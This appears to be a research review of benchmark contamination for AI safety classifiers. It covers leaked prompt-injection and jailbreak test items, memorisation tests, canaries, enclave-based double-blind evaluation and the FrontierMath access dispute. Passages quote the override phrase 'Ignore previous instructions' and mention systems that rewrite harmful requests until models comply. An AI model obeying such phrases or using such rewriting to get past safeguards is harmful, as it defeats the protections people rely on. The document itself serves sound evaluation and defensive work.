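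Any such search can also miss reworded items, and *K2-Horizon* acknowledges this limit in its own search. Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on programming problems. They identified training examples that were equivalent to test problems but worded differently, then ran several well-known developers' decontamination methods on them. The best method removed 6.5% of these examples for one benchmark and 0.3% for the other. Safety prompts are shorter, so results for them may differ.

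Translated test questions can raise a model's scores without being detected. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four language models on Arabic translations of test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and tested them on the English originals. Accuracy rose in all four, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen. The comparison models had no Arabic questions in their training data, so some of the gain may come from extra practice with exam questions. A test that looks for memorised text in a model's word probabilities did no better than chance on any of the four.

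HiveTraceLab's two prompt-injection sets contain the same 4,417 attacks, one set in Russian and the other in English. A search found 27.1% of the Russian set in the training data and 0.07% of the English set. HiveTraceLab warns that the English figure doesn't show that the English items are independent of the training data.

### Marks in the results table

The main results table compares 15 classifiers. HiveTraceLab marked five of its own ten scores with a dagger and gave the overlap for four of them in a note under the table. For the fifth, the English prompt-injection score, the note explains why a low measured overlap proves little. The abstract also reports the 27.1% overlap, in the sentence after the 0.999 recall that the overlap affects.

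HiveTraceLab uses a different mark (§) for two scores of a competitor, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3, because some of that model's training data came from Aegis-2.0 and overlaps with the test portion. It leaves these scores unadjusted and gives no percentage for the overlap. One of them, an F1 of 0.87 on Aegis-2.0 prompts, is the highest in its column.

The other 13 competitors are unmarked, but HiveTraceLab could not search their training data. *Baszta*, which describes a Polish classifier, states this limit beside its comparison, noting that the developers could check only their own training data.

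The marks are easy to lose, even within one document. A later table in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* repeats the ToxicChat score without its dagger. Elsewhere, the dagger marks an internal test set in one table and an earlier model from the same team in another.

The overall ranking has no overlap mark either. HiveTraceLab ranks 35 classifiers by the geometric mean of their scores on 19 groups of benchmarks. Its own HiveTraceGuard-Pro comes third with 0.7432, just ahead of Shieldstral-1.0-3B with 0.7420. A recalculation from the published group scores shows that HiveTraceGuard-Pro would lose third place if its recall on the Russian prompt injections were below about 94% instead of 99.9%. No other classifier in the main table exceeds 93.0% on that set, so the ranking may well depend on the overlap. HiveTraceLab warns that such a narrow lead is unstable, and reports that when it leaves out its three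 internal groups, four classifiers score higher than its own instead of two.

### Scores without the matching items

HiveTraceLab then removed matching items and scored its classifier again.

| Test set | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval attacks | The whole affected category | Recall | 0.806 | 0.784 |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 199 exact matches | F1 | 0.8229 | 0.8230 |
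| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 394 exact and partial matches | F1 | 0.8229 | 0.809 |
| Russian prompt injections | Several different rules | Recall | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Most of the other benchmarks changed by less than 0.005, and the largest change, on ToxicChat, was at most 0.017.

The S-Eval overlap was all in one category, in which published jailbreak text surrounds a harmful request. Recall there was 0.996, about 21 points higher than on the other attacks. The classifier may have memorised the jailbreak text during training, or such text may be easy for any classifier to recognise. Testing other classifiers on the same category would help to decide between these explanations, and anyone could do this because S-Eval and the competing classifiers are public.

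The small changes on Aegis-2.0 suggest that the classifier gained little from the specific prompts it had seen. However, HiveTraceLab doesn't report how many of those prompts had the same label in training and in the test, so conflicting labels may have cancelled out part of any gain.

Removing matched items can have a much larger effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of the 450 logic problems in a test shared a 13-gram with the training data. The test and training problems came from the same pool, which the researchers had assumed was for evaluation only. Removing the 175 problems changed the models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 points.

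### Why 0.999 is weak evidence

Removing the matching attacks could not change the Russian prompt-injection score by more than a tenth of a percentage point, whatever effect the overlap had. The classifier missed only 4 of the 4,417 attacks, a recall of 99.91%. Removing the 27.1% that matched leaves about 3,220 attacks. If all four misses are among the remaining attacks, recall is 3,216/3,220, or 99.88%, and if none are, it is 100%.

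HiveTraceLab does not treat the recall of 0.999 as an independent estimate of how well the classifier generalises, because the classifier has seen part of the test set. This caution is justified. A recall of 99.9% on the other 3,220 attacks would still be impressive if they were truly unexposed, but they probably aren't. They come from a repository that HiveTraceLab also used for training. It made further training examples by disguising some of the repository's prompts, for example by swapping characters, and the search can't find those. Exposure can also help with items that never leaked, as in the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues.

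HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed about 12% of the attacks in the English version of the set, compared with 0.1% in Russian. Several other classifiers also did better in Russian, but by less. Qwen3Guard's smallest version, which is the same size as HiveTraceGuard-Pro, missed 27% in English and about 11% in Russian. That is a ratio of about 2.5, compared with more than 100 for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Exposure to the Russian items would produce such a pattern, but so might HiveTraceLab's emphasis on Russian, which makes up 60% of its training data.

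The *Baszta* developers discarded one benchmark for overlap after their classifier reached a similarly high F1 on it, 0.997, at telling harmful from harmless prompts. On four other public benchmarks, after they removed all exact matches, its F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67. The developers attribute the 0.997 to memorisation, but the benchmarks define harm in different ways, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Unlike the *Baszta* developers, HiveTraceLab kept its result of 0.999 in the table and marked it.

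### The reserved set

Before development began, HiveTraceLab set aside 156 Russian dialogues. It tested the frozen classifier on them once and changed nothing afterwards. In every dialogue the user attempts an attack, usually a jailbreak, and an assistant replies. Labellers had marked 85 of the replies as harmful and 71 as safe.

The classifier caught 142 of the 156 attacks, a recall of 91.0% (95% interval 85.5% to 94.6%). This is well below the 99.9% on the partly exposed set, but the two sets contain different kinds of attack. Twelve of the 14 misses were jailbreaks. The classifier caught all 22 prompt injections in the reserved set, but with so few items the Wilson interval for that result extends down to about 85%.

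The classifier did much worse on the replies than in earlier tests. It wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies, a false positive rate of 0.563 (interval 0.448 to 0.673). The rates were 0.043 and 0.193 on the two development sets with replies that HiveTraceLab reports for comparison.

HiveTraceLab had used both of those sets to accept or reject versions of the classifier, so it may have picked a version that happened to do well on them, but that kind of luck is far too small to explain the difference. If the true rate on the first development set, which has 884 safe replies, were also 0.563, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. Choosing the best of 1,000 versions, all fixed beforehand, would then lower the measured rate by at most about 6 points on average, and the actual difference is 52 points. Repeatedly adjusting the training data in response to results could have a larger effect,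 but distribution shift is a more likely main cause.

The replies in the reserved set are unusual because they continue a role-play that the attacker started, and they count as safe if the assistant stays in character without giving harmful content. The classifier flagged 22 of 40 safe refusals and 18 of 31 safe replies that went along with the role-play. It also received each reply without the user's prompt, in a format meant for user messages. HiveTraceLab found that switching to the intended format hardly changed the scores on Aegis-2.0, but did not try this on the reserved set.

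Scores for other classifiers on the same 71 replies would show whether the replies are difficult for classifiers in general. HiveTraceLab reports none, and outsiders can't run the test because the set is private. Whatever its cause, the result is useful to a buyer because it shows that a product involving role-play could block many harmless replies, a risk that was hard to see from the two development scores.

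### What remains unknown

HiveTraceLab did not record how many times it tested versions of the classifier on its three development sets, and it acknowledges that those scores may be too high as a result. To measure how much scores vary between training runs, it trained the final design three times with different random starting points. The released classifier came from the first run, before the other two, so HiveTraceLab did not choose it for scoring best of the three. On the main Russian test with disguised prompts, the released classifier had an F1 of 0.852, and the three averaged 0.844.

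Nobody knows how much of the reserved set is in the training data. HiveTraceLab applied the same removal rules to the reserved set as to Aegis-2.0, where 21.3% of the prompts still overlapped, but didn't include the reserved set in the later search. If it overlapped at the same rate, 33 of its 156 attacks would have leaked. If the classifier caught all 33, its recall on the rest would be 109/123, or 88.6%, instead of 91.0%. The high false positive rate is harder to explain by overlap, unless the training data contained some of the safe replies with the label "unsafe".

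HiveTraceLab also adjusted only its own classifier's scores. On S-Eval attacks, for example, the two YuFeng-XGuard classifiers score 0.95, above HiveTraceLab's adjusted 0.784, but that 0.95 still includes the category that HiveTraceLab removed from its own result.

Outsiders can check some of the scores because the weights are public, and HiveTraceLab supplies code that reproduces its overall result on Aegis-2.0. Outsiders can't repeat the search for overlap without the training data, so they have to trust the developer on the 27.1%, the 21.3% and the low figures for other benchmarks. If HiveTraceLab listed the matching items in the public benchmarks, others could at least score every classifier with those items removed.

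### A simpler check

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (June 2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues report a shorter overlap check for Tri-Guard, a classifier that inspects an AI agent's next planned action and tells it to proceed, revise the plan or refuse. They compared its training data with six groups of text from two test benchmarks, including task descriptions and tool descriptions, and calculated the average overlap for runs of 1 to 13 words or tokens. The overlap depended heavily on run length. Short runs often matched because they consist of common phrases, but for runs of 10 the overlap was zero in all six groups. They conclude that Tri-Guard's results reflect generalisation and not memorisation.

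The check supports only the narrower conclusion that no long passage from those six groups appears word for word in the training data. At n = 10, any text shorter than ten words would pass automatically, and experiments by Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues suggest that values of n above 8 miss overlap that matters. Sun and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.4, rewrite the tasks they collected for training. If any of those tasks resembled test items, rewriting would have removed the shared wording but kept the content. They don't report testing the search on planted items, which could show how many rewritten tasks it would find.

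The six groups also leave out the wording of the injected attacks. Tri-Guard trained on attack templates from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and the test attacks use stock phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". If the InjecAgent templates contain the same phrases, Tri-Guard may have learned to react to them, and the check would still show zero overlap.

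## Can a declaration be checked, or the leakage prevented?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a classifier has memorised test items, but they can't show that its developer never saw any. Tests for memorisation are limited because most classifiers return only a verdict. Prevention is more reliable than detection, though it helps only with future tests. In an August 2026 pilot, the most ambitious attempt so far, Google ran a model inside encrypted hardware so that an outside evaluator could test it without showing Google the prompts.

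### Looking for memorised items from outside

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so anyone who can see those probabilities can calculate the probability of a whole text. This tends to be unusually high for text the model has memorised. In the prompt "Explain how to forge a doctor's prescription for sleeping pills", for example, a model that has never seen the prompt might give "sleeping" a probability of 5%, while one that has memorised it might give 60%. Stock phrases also get high probabilities, so testers subtract another model's result for the same text or look only at the least predictable words.

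A different test uses the order of the items. If a benchmark file lists its prompts in an arbitrary order, a model that never trained on the file should be no more likely to give that order the highest probability than any other. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the file as published and to 99 random reorderings. Without exposure, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first, so the false alarm rate is known in advance. But developers normally shuffle their examples before fine-tuning, which destroys the order, so the test is better suited to files that a web crawl copied whole.

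Testers can also reword the items and check whether the score falls. Rewording can change a classifier's verdicts even without exposure to the original items, so testers need to make the same comparison on prompts written after the classifier's release. If rewording lowers recall from 99% to 93% on the suspect prompts and from 90% to 87% on the new ones, only three of the six points lost on the suspect prompts may be due to memorisation.

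The tests based on probabilities cannot be run on a classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe". The rewording test still works, but each verdict gives little information. If 20 prompts leaked and an unexposed classifier would have got 18 of them right, memorisation can have corrected at most two verdicts, which is too few for any statistical test.

Even testers who can read a model's probabilities have high error rates, as in the translation experiment by Abbas and colleagues. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that most detection methods performed near chance when the contaminated training came last. The models had become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, so the leaked ones no longer stood out. Neither study used safety classifiers.

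A test that is useless for a single prompt can still detect leakage across many. For example, a test might score a leaked prompt above an unleaked one only 55% of the time. If a model had trained on all 1,200 public prompts from AILuminate, their average score would still be almost six standard errors above that of the 12,000 confidential prompts, assuming roughly normal scores. The comparison is fair only if both groups are random samples from the same pool, and it would not identify which public prompts the model had trained on.

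### Planted markers and decoys

A benchmark owner can put a canary string, a long random marker, into every copy of a test file so that developers can filter the file out of their training data. Outsiders can also give a model the first half of the marker and ask for the rest. If 16 hexadecimal digits are missing, there are about 18 quintillion possibilities, so a correct answer practically proves that the model trained on text containing the marker.

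A model's failure to complete the canary string is only weak evidence that the test prompts did not leak. Somebody may have copied the prompts without the string, or the developer may have removed the string and kept the prompts. A classifier that outputs only a label can't complete the string at all. In a questionnaire on the ways AILuminate could fail, Ghosh and colleagues list canaries in the sample prompts as a measure that version 1.0 had not adopted.

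Deliberately mislabelled prompts could work as markers for classifiers that return only a verdict. The owner would add 20 plainly harmless prompts to the file, label them harmful and leave them out of the scoring. A classifier with a false positive rate of 5% should flag about one of them. If its errors are independent, the chance of it flagging five or more is about 0.3%, so five flags would be strong evidence that it had learned the file's labels. This method is an inference from how memorisation works, not an established practice. It would miss a developer who relabelled the prompts before training on them.

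### Hashes and the order of events

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and the function's designers intended to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same one. A developer and a benchmark owner could use hashes as follows:

1. The developer freezes the classifier's weights, threshold and written instructions, and publishes a hash of them all.
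2. The owner adds a long random number to the test file, so that nobody can confirm a guess at its contents, and publishes the file's hash.
3. The evaluator checks that the classifier matches the developer's hash and runs the test.
4. When the owner retires the test set, it publishes the file and the random number. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the owner did not change any items or labels after seeing the scores.

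The hashes show that the classifier and the test set have not changed since a certain date, but they don't show what the developer knew before then. A developer who read all the prompts in February can still publish a hash in March. It can also publish hashes for 27 versions and later report only the best one, unless a public register records how many it has published.

If the classifier runs on the developer's own servers, the evaluator can't compute its hash, and the developer could substitute another version. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proving which model version is running is technically tractable with current methods. Customers could also use such proof to check that they are getting the classifier the evaluator tested.

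The order of events can prove more than the hashes alone. If the suppliers write the test prompts after the developer has published the classifier's hash, the classifier can't have been trained on them, though the developer may still know the labelling policy and the suppliers may reuse old templates. Readers have to trust the dates on the prompts. MLCommons (2026), describing a new system for maintaining AILuminate, plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and for what reason.

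An owner can also hash each prompt separately, with its own random number. If 200 of 1,000 prompts later leak, the owner can reveal those 200 and prove that they belonged to the original set, while the other 800 stay secret.

Access logs help check a declaration's claims about people and dates. Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable. However, a log can't record what an engineer told a colleague after closing the file, or who opened a copy stored elsewhere. Owners of public benchmarks usually have no log at all. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and never really learned who was using it.

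### Reserve prompts and retirement

The simplest way to stop one test from contaminating the next is to use every prompt only once. This is expensive, so for AILuminate, MLCommons instead keeps some prompts in reserve, separate from the practice and official sets. It can move reserve prompts into the official set and watch for signs of overfitting.

A classifier benchmark could do the same. Suppose a classifier has a recall of about 90% on 12,000 official prompts, and the benchmark's owner tests it on 1,000 reserve prompts from the same pool. The difference in recall would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the comparison would reveal serious overfitting but not a small leak.

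Official prompts stay confidential only if the company hosting the model keeps them confidential. MLCommons has agreements with providers because thousands of harmful prompts would otherwise trigger the providers' abuse detection systems. The prompts still reach the provider's servers, and the provider may be able to tell they are part of a test.

Developers can also take an online practice test. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, it uses the private grading system and a random sample of about half the full prompt set. Developers may use the results internally but can't publish them under the MLCommons name. A declaration should count every practice run as a query. The version 1.0 questionnaire lists a strict limit on the number of evaluations as another measure that was not adopted.

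MLCommons has some power to enforce its rules. Ghosh and colleagues explain that developers must mark results from old versions as obsolete and may not advertise a score for a system that differs from the one tested. MLCommons may exclude systems tuned to raise the score without becoming safer. It can check compliance by technical means and by asking developers for periodic declarations. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. The threat of a ban makes a false declaration risky, but it may also discourage developers from reporting honest mistakes.

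MLCommons plans to retire prompts when it finds a problem in the data, such as prompts that no longer separate strong systems from weak ones or that almost every system passes. A leak would trigger retirement under these criteria only after it had distorted the scores, so a known leak is a reason to retire the affected prompts at once.

Few benchmarks have such a plan, and Li and colleagues note that the field has no established norms for retiring or revising them. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework that assesses benchmarks against 57 ways they can fail. Across 26 benchmarks, the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. AILuminate's score may depend partly on its owner's answers. The AILuminate questionnaire, apparently an early version of BenchRisk, lists "Peter and Kurt" as having affirmed the entries, presumably Peter Mattson and Kurt Bollacker, two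 of the benchmark's authors.

### Showing developers their failures

A developer needs detailed examples to fix a classifier, but any test prompt it sees can no longer be used for blind testing. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they tested eight chat models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and sent each one both plainly and disguised by jailbreaks. Showing a developer five failures per hazard would use up 55 of the 264 requests (21%), along with all their disguised versions.

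Their solution is to tell developers the general cause of a failure and the safety property it affects, while protecting the test items. They publish an overall grade for each model, plus results by hazard and by type of attack averaged over all eight models. They withhold the specific attacks, the disguised prompts and the code, partly because criminals could use them.

This gives a developer limited help. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12% to 15% for several other types, but a developer can't tell from an average whether its own model has that weakness. It also can't tell how many of its recorded failures are grading errors. The automatic judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses in a comparison with human labels, but that rate can't apply to the whole test. If it did, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of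 all responses, and it flagged only 18.65% of those to the disguised prompts. The responses in the comparison were probably harder to judge.

Maple and colleagues reserve the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and argue that verification should not rely only on developers' own claims. One MLCommons member has already reviewed the attack code. Staff of Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft take part in the project, so reviews of this kind can expose a developer to test material. The developer should list any such reviews in its declaration.

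Revealing only the failures also biases the remaining test in the classifier's favor. Suppose a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the evaluator shows the developer the 100 misses and deletes them from the test. The unchanged classifier would then score 100% on the remaining 900. To avoid this, the evaluator can reveal a random 200 prompts, including about 20 misses, and keep the other 800 as a fair test. This removes about ten prompts from the test for each miss the developer sees.

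Practice prompts are an easier solution. If they come from the same pool as the official prompts, the evaluator can show the developer every failure on the practice set without revealing any official prompts. The next version of the jailbreak benchmark will draw its requests from AILuminate's official set, so a leak from either benchmark could then affect both.

### The 2024 trial

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, argues that existing ways of testing closed models do too little to protect evaluators' secrets. A possible remedy is a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

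OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial, which used no real secrets. The old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of both. The two organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and a shared log recorded every action. The process took 28 minutes with everybody on one call, including 1 minute 11 seconds for the computer to transfer the files, run the test and return the results.

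### The double-blind pilot of 2026

The 2026 pilot used real secrets on both sides. AVERI, the research institute that acted as evaluator, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Trask and colleagues describe the design as follows:

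1. One party starts an enclave, in this case on Google Cloud with a single NVIDIA H100 processor. The chip encrypts the working memory with a temporary key that it destroys at the end.
2. Each party checks what software the enclave is running, a step called attestation. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next, and the machine returns the hashes in a signed report. The parties compare them with the values they expect before sending anything.
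3. Both parties upload their code. Either may black out trade secrets, but an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. Adding two tables of numbers is allowed. Opening a network connection is not.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
5. The weights and prompts travel to the enclave in encrypted form. The model answers the prompts, the enclave sends the results to whichever party the two sides chose beforehand, and it shuts down.

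AVERI decrypted the responses and graded them itself. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot therefore shows one way to run a test but gives the public no information about Gemini's safety.

The pilot fell short of its design in the third step. Google's software for running Gemini included proprietary code that would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted an arrangement in which it could not inspect all the code or confine it to the agreed functions. The uninspected code could in principle have copied the prompts out of the enclave.

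Attestation had gaps too. Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected hashes, and AVERI could confirm that the system matched Google's hash. Ideally, anyone could also rebuild the enclave's software from its public source code and get the same hash. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce it. AVERI therefore could not confirm by rebuilding the system that the hash belonged to the published code, although outsiders have validated the build process.

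Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider would need the chip maker's help to break in. In this pilot, the cloud provider was Google, the company AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. There is no evidence that Google looked at them, but AVERI had to trust Google more than an enclave is meant to require. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the enclave, and neither company owned the model or the data. To copy that arrangement, Google would have to send its weights to another company's machines.

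Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. All three also co-wrote the technical paper that discloses these limits. The whole account comes from the participants, and half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google as an early funder of the software that coordinated the test. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for its work. AVERI does accept free model access from Google DeepMind and other developers.

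Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing time, according to NVIDIA's measurements. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck. The largest models would also need many connected processors, a setup the pilot did not try.

### Using an enclave for a safety classifier

The pilot tested a model that writes text, but a classifier would be easier to test this way. Many classifiers are small enough to run on one processor. Those built on public language models can run on open-source code, which would avoid relying on uninspected software. The correct labels can also go into the enclave with the prompts, so the computer can grade the classifier's answers and release only the counts needed to calculate recall and the false positive rate.

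The parties should release as little else as possible to the developer, because hidden code could disguise prompt text as results. A thousand safe-or-unsafe labels can carry about 125 characters of text, while a thousand scores with eight decimal places can carry about 3,300, enough for some 40 short prompts. A developer that runs the test repeatedly can learn something even from counts that contain no hidden text, so the evaluator still has to limit the number of runs.

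Enclaves are useful mainly for classifiers with secret weights. If the weights are public, as with Qwen3Guard and HiveTraceGuard-Pro, an evaluator can download the classifier and test it on its own computer without showing the developer anything.

### What happened before the test

An enclave can protect prompts during a test, but it can't show whether the developer had seen them earlier. If a supplier had sold Google the same reserve prompts a year before, the pilot would have run the same way. The evidence against prior exposure is that suppliers worked under non-disclosure agreements and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely with members of its working groups.

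A declaration for such a test would still need to cover people as well as files. The 2025 AILuminate paper lists one of the project's three chairs, Peter Mattson, as a Google employee. That doesn't mean he or anyone who trained Gemini saw the reserve prompts, but hardware can't settle the question. AILuminate's hazard definitions and sample prompts are also public, so the test was blind only with respect to its specific items.

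An enclave could, however, help search for earlier leakage. The benchmark owner would supply the private prompts, the developer would supply its training data, and both would approve an open-source search program. The only output would be the number of matches, so the owner would learn nothing else about the training data and the developer would not learn which prompts were in the test. This proposal is an inference from the pilot's design. Like any search for matching text, it could miss paraphrases and translations. It also would not detect whether the developer had left out part of its training data.

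## How should a declaration change trust in a proprietary benchmark result?

A high score on a proprietary benchmark is strong evidence that a classifier works well, but much weaker evidence if the developer had access to the test. A declaration is most useful when it shows which part of the score came from unseen material. In the worked example below, the same high score raises a buyer's confidence in a classifier from 30% to 86% if the test was blind, but only to 52% if the developer declares a large leak and publishes just the total score. Most owners of guardrail benchmarks don't publish enough for readers to know which case applies. The best-documented dispute about undeclared access concerns a mathematics benchmark.

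### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original and very hard mathematics problems, to test general-purpose AI models. Epoch announced it in November 2024, and many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). In a revised version of its paper, posted the same day as OpenAI's announcement, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention access to the problems.

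The terms became public in January 2025, after a contractor complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known of OpenAI's role. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions except for a planned set of 50. Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

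Epoch's staff described the withheld set in different ways. Besiroglu, quoted in Fortune, wrote that Epoch had a set OpenAI had not seen, which it could use to verify results independently. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on a set it was still developing, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI wrote in its clarification that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without the solutions. Anyone who read only Besiroglu's statement would have thought a blind check already existed. Separate entries for problems, solutions and dates in the declaration would have prevented the confusion.

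The verbal agreement covered only training. A comment in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that a company able to run the test whenever it likes can improve its systems faster, because it can keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI reportedly denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1, but outsiders can't check this.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported that it scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the gap between this score and the claimed 25% as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. But the gap is poor evidence of leakage because it has other possible explanations. OpenAI said that it had tuned the released model for speed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have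 used better supporting software or more computing time, and that OpenAI tested on 180 problems while Epoch used 290.

The choice of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The released model's score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the earlier 180 problems all belong to the later full set of 300, the most favourable case is that they include those 29 problems and all ten public ones, with the public ones also counted as correct. The model would then score 39 out of 180, or about 22%, which is still below 25%.

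More importantly, both tests used mostly exposed problems. If the 300 problems in Epoch's set are the 300 that OpenAI commissioned, the company had the solutions to at least 240 of the 290. So comparing 25% with 10% can't measure the effect of exposure. But the lower score suggests that the released o3 had not memorised many solutions, because a model that had should have scored well above 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, now states the conflict of interest next to its scores: OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It reports scores on the "private sets", which are private only in that the public can't see them. It gives no separate score for the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks, so readers still can't make the comparison that Epoch planned the withheld set for. Even that score would be imprecise with 50 problems. A model that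 solved 12 of them (24%) would have a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%.

Epoch AI gives more detail about some individual tests, in disclosures of a sentence or two each. It discloses that xAI paid for the evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, and that Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. It ran a DeepSeek model on another company's servers for data security. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, an analysis that pools many runs, identifies 16 that OpenAI conducted and Epoch graded.

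### What carries over to safety classifiers

Readers needed to know about OpenAI's ownership and access on the day they saw the 25% result, but they found out a month later. The evaluator's contract caused part of the delay, so a benchmark owner should refuse any term that stops it from naming a funder or describing the funder's access. A promise not to train on the benchmark should also be in writing, and it should rule out using the benchmark to choose a threshold or a version.

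Epoch's plan to withhold only the solutions would work badly for a safety benchmark. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, so a company that has only the questions can't easily get the answers. But anyone can label most safety prompts in seconds, so withholding the labels protects only the borderline cases. An owner who wants a blind test has to withhold the prompts as well.

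Leakage is also harder to notice in a classifier's score than in a FrontierMath score. A model that can't solve FrontierMath problems scores close to zero, so a score of 25% attracted attention immediately. A classifier that guesses at random is right about half the time, and many working classifiers score above 80%, so a five-point improvement from leaked prompts would look like ordinary progress.

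### Who builds the guardrail benchmarks

Lakera sells a prompt-injection detector, Lakera Guard, and owns PINT, a benchmark for such detectors. PINT's 3,007 English inputs include some from public datasets and some from Lakera's own database of attacks, although Lakera (2024) presents PINT as a neutral test that avoids well-known public datasets. Lakera Guard ranks first with 98.1%, followed by Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails with 92.8%.

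Lakera declares that its detector is "not directly trained" on any PINT input, and that it won't train on these inputs even if users submit them. Few owners declare this much, but the statement doesn't cover training on other attacks from the same database. Lakera also doesn't say whether its staff used PINT to set a threshold or choose a version. In Fomin's experiments, training on other prompts from the same source raised accuracy by 1 to 25 points, a range that includes Lakera Guard's 5.3-point lead.

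White Circle, which also makes moderation models, declares less. In *CircleGuardBench*, it presents a benchmark and releases the leaderboard together with two of its own models, which it says outperform several rivals on all key metrics. It lists public sources for the prompts, including HarmBench and BeaverTails, and describes an automatic system that rewrites harmful requests until they get past a model. It does not say whether the people who trained its models had access to the test prompts or to that system.

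White Circle also designed the scoring formula, which combines accuracy with speed. A perfectly accurate but very slow classifier scores at most 0.7. Rewarding speed is reasonable for a live product, but a developer that knows how fast its own models are can tell in advance whether such a formula will favour them. A declaration should therefore give the date the owner fixed the formula.

Vendors often come first on their own benchmarks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) mentions another case, the AI Guardrails Index, whose publisher's products top most categories. Leakage is one possible reason. A vendor may also build its classifier and benchmark around the same idea of what counts as an attack, publish only the benchmarks it wins, or have the best product.

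Artificial Analysis sells no classifier. It made its comparison "in partnership with NVIDIA", whose models are among those tested. It states that it conducted the analysis independently but doesn't explain what NVIDIA contributed. It publishes every instruction it gave the classifiers, which would help others repeat the test, and all 7,232 prompts come from public datasets. However, it reports nothing about overlap between these datasets and the classifiers' training data.

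Readers can easily find some of the exposure in other documents. The research institute AI2 made both WildGuardTest, one of the three datasets, and WildGuard, one of the classifiers in the comparison. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark with a table of classifiers' training data, lists the companion set WildGuardTrain as WildGuard's source. WildGuard has therefore trained on material related to a dataset that makes up a third of the headline average. If this raised its F1 on that dataset by 9 points, the average would rise by 3.

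Another dataset in the comparison, XSTest, contains harmless prompts that look harmful. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM used ten XSTest categories, with examples, to generate training prompts for its classifier. Artificial Analysis tested a later version of Granite Guardian. If IBM kept that training data, the later version has indirect exposure to XSTest as well.

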